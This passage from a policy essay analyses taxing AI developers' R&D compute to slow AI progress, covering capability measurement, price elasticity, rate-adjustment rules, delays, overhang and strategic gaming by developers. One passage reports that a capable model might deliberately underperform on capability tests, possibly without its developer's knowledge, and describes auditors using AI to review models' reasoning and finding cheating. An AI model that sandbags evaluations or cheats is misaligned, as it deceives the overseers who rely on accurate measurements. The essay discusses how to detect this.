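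Part of the spread comes from these different definitions, and part from limited data. One common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed similarly. Taken literally, that is a fivefold improvement in a month, which compounds to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such pairs this way, and pairs that imply more plausible rates can still mislead.

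Better training methods also let developers with fewer chips become dangerous. A result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years if methods improved threefold a year, and ten if they improved tenfold a year. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering any threshold based on training compute, and that the approach would probably fail if a single consumer chip became enough for a dangerous training run. A charge that exempted small developers would have the same problem.

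A charge on compute may speed up the search for training methods that use less of it. Suppose a training run takes ten million chip-hours and a chip-hour costs $2.50. A method that halves the compute saves $12.5 million. With a charge of another $2.50 per chip-hour, it saves $25 million, which doubles the developer's financial incentive to look for it. But training the same model with half the compute lowers the developer's bill without making anyone safer, whereas a factory that makes the same steel with half the smoke reduces the harm that a pollution charge is meant to reduce.

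### Whether experiments hold methods back

Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If compute is the main constraint on research, a charge on R&D compute also slows algorithmic progress, even though it rewards developers for seeking efficiency.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out this argument formally. Let A be the efficiency of methods and E the compute that developers use for experiments. In their model, methods improve according to

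dA/dt = kA^(1−β)E^λ

where k is a constant, λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is kE^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with both growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, methods eventually improve half as fast too. When compute for training also grows half as fast, so does the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Adding human researchers to the model changes the reduction from 50% to about 45%.

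The table shows how this argument applies to a charge that lowers compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year. All the figures are yearly growth factors.

| Improvement in methods now | Effective growth now | With the charge, if methods improve as before | With the charge, if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 5.4 |

In every row of the last column, effective compute grows 57% more slowly on a logarithmic scale. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, an official can therefore predict how much a compute target will slow progress without knowing how fast methods are improving. Otherwise, the effect depends heavily on that rate, which nobody knows.

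Their evidence is suggestive. OpenAI's R&D compute and the length of tasks its models could complete both grew at fairly constant rates for years, as the model predicts. But two steady trends cannot show what would happen if one slowed. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each built with nearly the same methods throughout. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. This supports the assumption about how training compute affects capabilities, but does not test whether a shortage of compute slows the discovery of new methods.

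*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a different reason to expect progress in methods and growth in compute to slow together. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains like these appear only as developers scale up, slower growth in compute delays them. But Ho notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

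Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so developers need large experiments to find out which ones work. But Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Much of that data comes from AI models, and generating it counts as R&D compute if the developer does it on its own chips.

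The strongest evidence against relying on this constraint is that AI models now do some of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings at Anthropic as progress roughly doubling in speed, mostly because of AI, with no bottleneck in sight. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that extra research labour, human or artificial, cannot substitute for compute.

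A broad charge would still have some effect, because AI systems that do research also need chips. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the hours that a company's coding agents spend improving its models count as capabilities research. But the agents also become more productive, so an hour of R&D compute in 2027 may produce more research than an hour did in 2026. The actual outcome is probably between the last two columns of the table, and it may move towards the worse one as AI takes over more of the work.

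### Measuring what models can do

Capability measures include algorithmic progress automatically, since it does not matter to a test whether a model improved through better methods or more compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

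score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Because different models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, researchers can estimate C, D and s together and add harder benchmarks once models have mastered the old ones.

Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A government trying to pace AI progress might care more about skill at AI research than about the overall score, because that skill could accelerate it.

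*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR uses human experts to establish how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. Human time serves here as a measure of a task's difficulty, so the model itself may take more or less than four hours.

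An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is fast enough for a charge that changes once or twice a year. Precision is a bigger problem. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because too few of the long tasks are ones the best models fail. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so that interval covers more than two years of progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

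Estimates of progress on the ECI have wide margins too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An official would leave the charge roughly where it was if the estimate were near 1.1, but raise it sharply if it were near 2.9.

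Such disagreements become worse near a threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No money depended on the difference, but if a higher charge began at 2, every developer would have a reason to prefer the analysis that produced 1.97.

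A developer could also game the measure by training a model to do badly when it recognises a test. A capable model might deliberately underperform without its developer's knowledge. Developers would still have commercial reasons to want high scores for the models they sell, so the temptation would be greatest with unreleased models, which only the developer uses and which may matter most for AI research.

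The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could train the model further on AI research tasks and see whether hidden ability appears, or use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to fail. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning when evaluating the model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also detected many cases of cheating. However, no tax depended on that evaluation, and a more capable model may be harder to catch.

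Capability measurements also come late, because auditors can test a model only once it exists, while they can count compute as developers use it. If a training run produced a model far above the target, a higher charge would slow its successor but would not undo the run. Capability is also not the same as danger, since a company may closely supervise one powerful model and barely monitor another.

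### Incidents and assessed risk

Counting incidents seems to measure the harm more directly. In *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes a congressional bill, the Frontier Act, that would require the developers it covers to report critical safety incidents. A government could raise the charge when incidents became more frequent.

Serious incidents are too rare to give a steady measure. If they happen independently at an average rate of four a year, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one year in twenty, and none or one in about one year in eleven. Minor incidents are more common, but the number found depends on how closely companies watch their systems. A charge on reported incidents would therefore discourage companies from looking for incidents and reporting them, because a developer that installed better monitoring would find more and pay more.

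The incident count could stay low until a catastrophe. Incidents are more useful as a reason to revise the target than as an anchor for the charge, especially when an investigation shows that existing tests missed a danger.

Assessed risk is the only candidate that directly targets the danger, including how well a company controls its models. But it is slow to assess and hard to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, and it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A court could see such evidence in private, but the public and rival developers would have to trust the assessors' number, even though it set everyone's charge.

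Assessors can agree about the danger and still disagree about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is useful to a legislature deciding whether a target is too loose, but would give little help to an official choosing between $2.50 and $3 a chip-hour.

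### Ranking the candidates

The table rates how well each candidate could anchor the charge, assuming the law gives auditors access to the companies. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Candidate | Measurable | Soon enough | Tracks the danger | Responds to the charge | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor |
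| R&D compute | Good | Good | Fair, but worse each year | Good | Fair |
| Capability measures | Fair | Fair | Good | Slow | Fair |
| Incident counts | Poor | Poor | Fair | Weak | Poor |
| Assessed risk | Poor | Poor | Best in principle | Uncertain | Poor |

R&D compute is the best single anchor, mainly because officials could see within weeks whether developers had responded. It is also clearly the best base for the charge, because auditors can count chip-hours and developers can decide not to use them, unlike benchmark points or percentages of risk. The amount of R&D compute is more useful than its share of total compute, since research can keep growing while the share stays fixed.

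Capability ranks second, and it would rank first if officials could measure it precisely and quickly. Assessed risk ranks third, as a periodic check on whether the target still makes sense. The compute used in the largest training runs is a reasonable basis for a backup limit but a poor guide to the pace of progress. Incident counts rank last because a developer can lower its count by looking less carefully for incidents.

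A government could use more than one of these quantities. It could charge for R&D compute and adjust the rate according to capability, as Baumol and Oates would charge for waste and adjust the rate according to the state of the river. The AI Futures Project would adjust its compute floors in a similar way. Calero suggests faster growth in the ECI as one possible trigger for a slowdown, alongside the share of compute that companies use for AI research.

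Suppose a government wants the best ECI score to rise by seven points a year instead of 14. It guesses that R&D compute should grow no more than twofold a year and adjusts the charge until developers meet that limit. After a year, compute has doubled but the index has risen by ten points. The government lowers the limit to 1.5-fold a year and raises the charge until developers meet it. It can do this without knowing whether methods improved faster than expected or its first guess was wrong.

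R&D compute and the capability index suit different timescales. If the measured change in the index can be off by two points in either direction, a true rise of seven points over a year will show up as five to nine. Over three months, a true rise of 1.75 points could look like a fall, or like more than twice the intended pace. Models that appear in those three months also depend on research done before the charge last changed. An official who reacted to every reading would often raise the charge for no reason. It would be safer to adjust the charge every few months according to R&D compute, and to use capability once or twice a year to decide how fast that compute may grow.

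## How fast the charge would have to rise

In Baumol and Oates's river example, officials can stop raising the charge once the water is clean. To hold down growth in R&D compute, officials would have to keep raising the charge, because developers want several times as much compute every year. If demand grows fourfold a year, a charge that halves developers' use still leaves them using twice as much as the year before, and demand will quadruple again the next year. How fast the charge must rise depends mostly on the price elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent.

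### The rate formula

A simple way to describe developers' demand for R&D compute is

C = A[p(1 + τ)]^(−ε)

Here C is the compute they use in a year, p is the price per unit of compute before the charge, τ is the charge as a fraction of that price, and ε is the price elasticity. The term A covers everything else that affects demand, such as how much money investors offer and how useful another experiment would be. The charge multiplies the price by 1 + τ, so a charge of 100% doubles it.

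Without a charge, compute grows by a factor G₀ each year, because A rises and p falls. If the price multiple 1 + τ grows by a factor m during the year, growth drops to G₀ × m^(−ε). Setting this equal to the target growth factor G* gives

m = (G₀/G*)^(1/ε)

Suppose R&D compute would grow fourfold a year without a charge, and the government wants it to grow twofold. Fourfold is somewhat slower than recent spending suggests for Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the charge as a percentage of the untaxed price at the time.

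| Price elasticity | Yearly growth of the price multiple | Charge after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 41% | 100% | 183% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 300% | 700% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 300% | 1,500% | 6,300% |

None of these charges stops AI research. In every row, developers use eight times as much R&D compute after three years as at the start, instead of 64 times as much.

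A charge that rises once and then stays fixed achieves much less. With an elasticity of one, a 100% charge halves compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the charge sets developers back six months, after which they advance as quickly as before. A commenter on an internet forum similarly argued that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months. In general, a fixed percentage charge delays compute by ε × ln(1 + τ)/ln G₀ years. In the earlier example, where growth settled at 50% once the charge reached $2.50 a chip-hour, the official would have to keep raising the charge to hold growth at that rate.

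The percentages look more alarming than the dollar amounts because compute gets cheaper. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates, computing that costs $2.50 today would cost about $1.68 in a year, $1.13 in two years and $0.76 in three. With an elasticity of one, the charges in the table would then be $1.68, $3.38 and $5.29, and the full price that developers pay would rise by about a third a year. A charge fixed in dollars would also permanently slow growth somewhat, because falling chip prices would lower the full price by a smaller proportion. But on these figures, it could not hold growth below about 2.7-fold for long, however high the government set it.

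The elasticity also determines how much developers spend. If it is one, they spend as much on R&D compute as they would have without the charge, but after three years seven eighths of the money goes to the government. If it is 0.5, they spend eight times as much by then, and the government gets 98% of it. No developer could keep that up. Long before then, some would run out of money and cut back much faster than a constant elasticity implies, so the last row of the table probably overstates both how high the charge would have to rise and how much companies could pay.

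### How strongly developers respond to price

Nobody has measured the price elasticity of frontier R&D compute. The closest estimate is for tokens, which developers sell. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above one, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses buy tokens from hundreds of AI models. Several companies often run the same model at different prices, so the researchers could see how usage shifted as those prices changed from day to day.

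That number is probably too high for the market as a whole. When one company raises its price, some customers buy the same model from another company, but if every frontier developer paid the charge, those customers would have no cheaper seller to switch to. The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. And a business that buys tokens for a customer-service app may respond to price differently from a developer that fears losing a race.

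*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research, which measures how far developers shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is high, a developer facing a charge can run fewer experiments and hire more researchers to design better ones. If it is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra compute.

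The two models gave opposite answers. The first gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, because compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and developers had bought far more of it per employee. The second counted experiments close to the size of the best AI models instead of raw compute. As AI models grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages, but developers kept running them. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

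The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one of four developers in one year between 2014 and 2024. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) noted that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to labour but left that possibility out of its own model.

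A standard formula in labour economics connects substitution to the elasticity that the official needs:

ε = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, s is compute's share of research costs, and η is the percentage by which developers cut their research when it becomes 1% more expensive. The first term covers developers that do the same research with less compute, and the second covers developers that do less research. The next table shows results for two values of η, assuming that compute is 70% of research costs. The last column is the first-year charge that would reduce growth from fourfold to twofold.

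| Substitution (σ) | Response of research to its cost (η) | Price elasticity (ε) | First-year charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1 | 1.47 | 60% |
| 2.58 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 102% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 169% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | about 2,600% |

This range is too wide to set a rate by, and it may shift over time. When AI agents take over the work of human researchers, that labour runs on chips too, so a developer can no longer avoid the charge by replacing compute with labour. Compute's share of costs then approaches 100%, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the elasticity depends only on how much research developers are willing to give up.

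Even for carbon, which economists have studied for decades, forecasts of the response to a tax differ widely. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes an exercise in which 11 economic models simulated the same tax, starting at $25 a ton in 2020 and rising by 5% a year. The models' estimates of how much emissions would fall over the following decade varied greatly.

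An R&D chip-hour costs a developer what the chip could have earned by serving customers. A charge on R&D compute alone would move chips to customers and lower those earnings, so the charge would have to be higher to make up the difference. In Larsen and Dean's sample breakdown, research uses about three times as much compute as serving customers. If every frontier developer had that split and moved half its research compute to customers, customers would get two and a half times as much compute. With a demand elasticity of one and no other suppliers, the price they pay would fall by 60%. A chip-hour that used to earn $2.50 would then earn $1. To make R&D cost developers $5 per chip-hour, the official would have to charge $4 instead of $2.50.

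The price might fall by less than that while customers are waiting for capacity. The investor Tunguz quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, as saying in 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained". Later, developers would also buy fewer chips if their existing chips earned less.

### Finding the rate by trial and error

Trial and error could make up for this ignorance. But when demand keeps growing, Baumol and Oates's instruction to raise the charge whenever the result falls short can be read in several ways, some of which do not work.

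Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, one more than the target. Suppose the official raises the price multiple by half a doubling, or 41%, for each doubling by which the previous year's growth exceeded the target. With an elasticity of one, the first increase lowers growth from two doublings to one and a half, or 2.8-fold. Growth is then half a doubling too high, so the next increase is only a quarter of a doubling, and growth speeds up again to 1.75 doublings, or 3.4-fold.

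Growth eventually settles at about 3.2-fold. It can never reach the target under this rule, because the official would then stop raising the charge and growth would return to fourfold. A stronger response would not solve the problem. If the official doubled the price for each doubling of excess, growth would keep alternating between fourfold and twofold, and with a still stronger response the swings would grow each year.

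A better rule adjusts the yearly increase instead of the charge. The official starts with the same increase of half a doubling. Growth is still half a doubling too high the next year, so the official repeats that increase and adds a quarter of a doubling. The increases approach one doubling a year, the rate the formula requires, without the official needing to know the formula or the elasticity. Growth falls from fourfold to 2.8, 2.4 and then 2.2, and continues toward twofold.

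However, the level of compute stays too high. Growth exceeded the target by one doubling in the first year, half a doubling in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, which adds up to two doublings. Compute therefore ends up at four times the level it would have reached by doubling every year from the start, and the rule does not correct this excess.

To return compute to the path, the official could add another quarter of a doubling to the yearly increase for every doubling that compute is above the path. The table compares the three rules, assuming an elasticity of one and no charge in the first year.

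| | Raise the charge when growth is too fast | Adjust the yearly increase | Adjust the increase and return to the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Year 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Year 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Year 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Year 5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Year 6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Compute after six years, relative to the path | 19 times | 3.9 times | 1.1 times |

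Only the third rule keeps the promise of doubling each year, but by the fifth year its charge is about 2,400% of the untaxed price, compared with about 735% under the second rule. Developers also face years of growth below the official target because the first charge came late.

The second and third rules still depend on the elasticity to some extent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the official follows the second rule as before, the excess shrinks by only a quarter each year, and compute ends up 16 times above the path. If developers respond four times as strongly as in the table, growth under the second rule keeps swinging between fourfold and zero. An official who did not know the elasticity would have reason to start with small corrections, but these leave compute furthest above the path.

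Harris and Pizer (2020) found in *Using Taxes to Meet an Emission Target* that simple rules for adjusting a carbon tax gained much of the advantage that the best possible adjustments have over a tax that ignores emissions. The best adjustments are fairly complicated and imitate a permit market. The result for simple rules may not carry over to compute. American carbon emissions do not quadruple every year, so a carbon tax set at the wrong rate one year is still roughly right the next.

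### Delays

All these examples assume that developers respond fully within a year and that the government acts as soon as it sees the figures. If Congress spent one more year debating the levy while compute grew fourfold, compute would be twice as high as the target path allowed. Returning to the path within the following year would require holding compute flat, with a charge of 300% instead of 100%.

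Legislatures could also slow down every later adjustment. The World Resources Institute's *Achieving U.S. Emissions Targets with a Carbon Tax* describes a proposal by the economist Joseph Aldy under which the president would recommend a new carbon tax rate and put it to a vote. If the recommendation failed, the old rate would continue. Keeping the old rate is a reasonable default for carbon, but for R&D compute it would in effect be a decision to let growth speed up again.

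Chips add another delay. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* cites Laurent Gil of the software company Cast AI as saying that companies buy GPUs years in advance. According to Tunguz, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the demand his company already had for 2028 "striking". Chips may also arrive before there is anywhere to put them. *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft as saying in October 2025 that he might have chips in inventory that he could not plug in. Some of the chips that developers ordered in 2026 will therefore arrive after the charge has changed several times.

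A new charge can do little about chips already on order or data centres already built, except lead developers to use them for something other than R&D, which they can do quickly. It affects new orders later, and an official who does not wait for that effect will raise the charge too far.

Even a short delay can make a good rule fail. Suppose the official adjusts the charge's yearly increase by a full doubling for each doubling of excess growth. With an elasticity of one and no delay, growth drops to the target after a single correction. If each correction takes an extra year to work, compute grows by factors of 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4 in successive years, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The official sees fourfold growth in the second year, before the first correction has had any effect, and makes another. Once both take effect, compute stops growing for two years. The official then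 cuts the yearly increase, but the cuts also take effect too late.

If the official makes corrections half as large, the cycle dies out and growth approaches twofold after several years, but compute meanwhile rises to nearly six times the target path. Measuring R&D compute every few weeks would help the official see an error sooner, but chip orders would not change any faster.

Capabilities would lag behind compute as well, because developers would still be applying what they had learned from earlier experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute and task length, progress in methods takes months to move halfway to its new rate. The same paper reports that OpenAI expects the growth of its compute to slow from about 2028. If growth slowed across the industry, an official could raise the charge more slowly, and could stop raising it if untaxed growth fell to twofold. Removing the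 charge would still cause a burst of growth.

### What happens when the charge comes down

Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls the built-up potential for that burst an overhang. While a policy holds back one part of AI development, other parts keep improving, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. When the government lifts the restriction, developers can do much more than they could when it began. Capabilities then grow faster for a while than they would have without the policy, although they may not catch up completely.

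Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch factories to AI chips. When companies learned what large language models could do, much of the industry they needed already existed.

The formula shows how large a rebound could be if a new government repealed the charge. With an elasticity of one, the charge is 700% after three years, and developers use an eighth of the R&D compute they would otherwise want. If the charge disappeared overnight, developers would immediately want eight times as much. If the charge had applied to all AI chips, a shortage would limit the rebound, because nobody would have built the extra chips. A charge on R&D compute alone would limit it less, because developers would have kept many of the chips to serve customers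 and could switch them back to research within days.

This would be especially dangerous if the repeal came as models approached dangerous capabilities. Calero warns that even a slowdown that ended before then could leave researchers with less time in that period than no slowdown would have.

Calero suggests that a long slowdown might reduce the overhang it creates. Chip makers improve their products partly by making and selling a lot of them, so if developers bought fewer chips for years, hardware would improve more slowly. An R&D charge would weaken this effect too, because customers would still pay for chips to run existing models.

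Lowering the charge gradually would avoid a sudden jump in demand, but it could take a long time. Suppose untaxed demand still grew fourfold a year and the government would accept fivefold growth while it phased out the 700% charge. With an elasticity of one, the phase-out would take more than nine years. If untaxed growth had fallen to twofold, it would take three years with growth held to fourfold. It would therefore make sense to keep the charge until demand growth slowed by itself. Calero mentions keeping a slowdown in place until AI progress naturally tapers off.

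Developers that expected an early repeal would keep ordering chips and rent them to customers for a year or two while they waited. The charge would then hold down R&D for as long as it lasted but do little to reduce the capacity for research afterwards. Calero points out that a larger overhang also increases the incentive to cheat, since a developer that breaks the rules can gain a larger jump in capability.

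### When a few developers can move the rate

So far we have assumed that developers respond to the charge without trying to influence it, as Baumol and Oates assume of firms in their least-cost proof. In the last footnote of their 1971 paper, they note that problems can arise if a firm takes account of its own effect on the rate, and refer readers to work by the economist Peter Bohm. A developer with a quarter of the industry's R&D compute has a large effect on the rate, whereas one factory among hundreds in a city has almost none.

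*Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms* (Moledina, Coggins and colleagues, 2003) studies a regulator who updates a policy according to the industry's past performance and does not realise that firms know this. Under a tax, firms cut their emissions more than the current rate justifies, so that the regulator will conclude that the tax is too high and lower it. Under a permit system, firms that trade permits push up the price to make cuts look expensive, and the regulator responds by issuing more permits. The tax works better if the firm with low costs sets the permit price, and permits work better if the firm with high costs sets it.

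The earlier example with 200 units of R&D compute shows why a developer would cut more than it has to. Together, developers give up one unit for each dollar of the charge, so a charge of $60 brings them down to the target of 140 units. Suppose four identical developers each use 35 units at the target, and the official lowers the charge by $0.10 a year for every unit their combined use falls below it. If one developer cuts an extra unit this year, it saves $0.10 on each of its 35 units, or $3.50, in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth $35 today.

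Each developer is therefore willing to give up a unit worth $60 to it when the charge is only $25, and the industry meets the target at the lower charge. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, give the general formula for this gap:

gap = αX*/(Nδ)

Here α is how much the official changes the rate for each unit above or below the target, X* is the target, N is the number of firms and δ is the discount rate. With 40 developers instead of four, the gap in the example would be $3.50 instead of $35. The gap grows when the official adjusts the rate more quickly, but fast adjustment also limits the damage from a bad first charge.

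Vossler and colleagues tested this on American students, who played in groups of four and earned money according to their choices. Each student chose how much to emit, and the tax rose or fell depending on whether the group exceeded its standard. The groups met the standard on average, as the theory predicts. A tax of 2,400 in the experiment's currency would have produced this result if nobody had tried to influence the rate. In three of the four versions in which students paid tax on their own emissions, the rate settled between about 1,170 and 1,480. In the fourth, which began with a high rate that adjusted slowly, it settled near 2,500.

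For pacing, this kind of manipulation is fairly harmless, since developers still meet the target and just pay the government less. But the charge no longer shows legislators what a further cut would cost, as it could in Baumol and Oates's scheme. In the example, they would see $25 and might tighten the target, although the next unit would cost developers $60. The policy also stops being the cheapest one if only some developers plan ahead. In one of Vossler and colleagues' calculations, four firms have the same costs but only one plans ahead, and that firm emits 9.6 units while each of the others emits 12.8.

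AI developers might also use extra compute to push the rate up and hurt their rivals. Suppose a developer uses a fraction f of the industry's R&D compute. When the rate rises, it pays f of the total increase and its rivals pay 1 − f. It gains from the rise if it values each dollar its rivals lose at more than f/(1 − f) dollars of its own. That threshold is one dollar for a developer with half the compute and 25 cents for one with a fifth. By this arithmetic, a smaller developer has more reason to push the rate up, unless it is also so short of money that the higher rate would hurt it more.

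A growth target also gives every developer a reason to use as much compute as possible before the charge begins. If the government allows compute to double from its 2027 level, using 20% more in 2027 would allow 20% more in every later year for the same measured growth. The government could prevent this by choosing a base year that had already ended when it announced the policy, but it would need reliable records for that year.

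### Keeping the rate out of developers' hands

A government could announce the whole schedule of charges in advance, for example doubling the price multiple every year for five years. Nothing developers did would then affect the rate, and they would know the future rates when they ordered chips. Calero's version would let somebody override the schedule.

A fixed schedule rules out adjusting the charge by trial and error, so compute can miss its target path. A schedule that doubles the price multiple each year cuts growth to twofold if the elasticity is one. If the elasticity is 0.5, growth is 2.8-fold, and after three years compute is 2.8 times the target. If it is 1.5, growth is only 1.4-fold, and compute ends up about 65% below the target. Developers would also have a reason to bring research forward, although the policy is meant to slow it down. If the full price of compute rises by a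 third each January, an experiment that costs $5 million in December will cost $6.7 million a few weeks later, so a developer will run it in December if it can.

Each developer's rate could instead depend on what its rivals do. Since no developer could change its own rate, each would treat it as given, as Baumol and Oates's proof requires. No published AI proposal appears to include such a formula. An invented example shows why it might backfire. Developers A, B and C start with 100, 60 and 40 units of R&D compute, and the target is twofold growth. A quadruples its compute while B and C double theirs.

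| Developer | Its own growth | Growth of its rivals' compute | What happens to its rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | No extra rise |
| B | 2.0 | 3.4 | Extra rise |
| C | 2.0 | 3.3 | Extra rise |

B and C pay a higher charge because A broke the target. This might not matter much in an ordinary industry, where A would gain nothing from its rivals' higher bills. But in a race to build the best model, A could use the formula to raise its rivals' costs.

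Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, proposes a different way to regulate a few strategic polluters. Under Karp's "smart tax", the government announces a schedule that ties the rate to total emissions in the same period. Each polluter knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and considers how its emissions will affect the rate. With the right schedule, polluters acting only in their own interest emit what they would if they were all trying to maximise their combined welfare. Karp thinks the tax is practical with a few polluters but impractical with a very large number, who would need too much information.

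For AI, such a schedule would remove the year's wait between a reading above the target and a higher charge. Suppose the full price of R&D compute rises by about 3% for every 1% by which the industry's total exceeds the target. If the official had underestimated demand so badly that compute would reach twice the target under a fixed charge, this schedule would limit the excess to about 19%, assuming that demand has an elasticity of one and developers take the price as given. Developers that considered their own effect on the price would cut back further. A developer with half the industry's compute would effectively pay two and a half times the posted price for another unit, because buying it would also raise the price of all its other units. One with a tenth of the compute would effectively pay 1.3 times the posted price. This departs from a uniform charge, but it puts more pressure on the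 largest developers, whose compute may be the most dangerous.

Karp's polluters all suffer from their combined pollution, and none of them benefits from another's costs. A developer could still hurt its rivals under a smart tax, though it would pay the higher rate too. The official would also have to raise the target total along its path every year, and would still need the second or third rule to correct a schedule that was too low throughout.

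Finally, the legislature could let an agency set the rate, much as many governments let a central bank set interest rates. An agency that met every quarter could act on a bad reading without waiting for a vote. Unlike a formula, it could also use judgement. For example, it could decline to lower the charge if one developer's compute dropped suddenly just before a review, or if a chip shortage held everyone back.

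The same discretion would give a few rich companies one obvious target to lobby. The agency would also depend on those companies for much of its information. Calero doubts that a central body could keep up with rapid AI progress, and suggests automatic triggers that would take effect before such a body acted.

These remedies could work together. Congress would set the target path and a default yearly increase in the charge, based on a cautious guess at the elasticity. The agency could speed up or slow down the increase within published limits, but would have to explain why. A hard limit on compute would serve as a backup in case the charge failed. If the agency did nothing, or Congress could not agree, the charge would keep rising at the default rate, so anyone who wanted to end the slowdown would have to win a vote.
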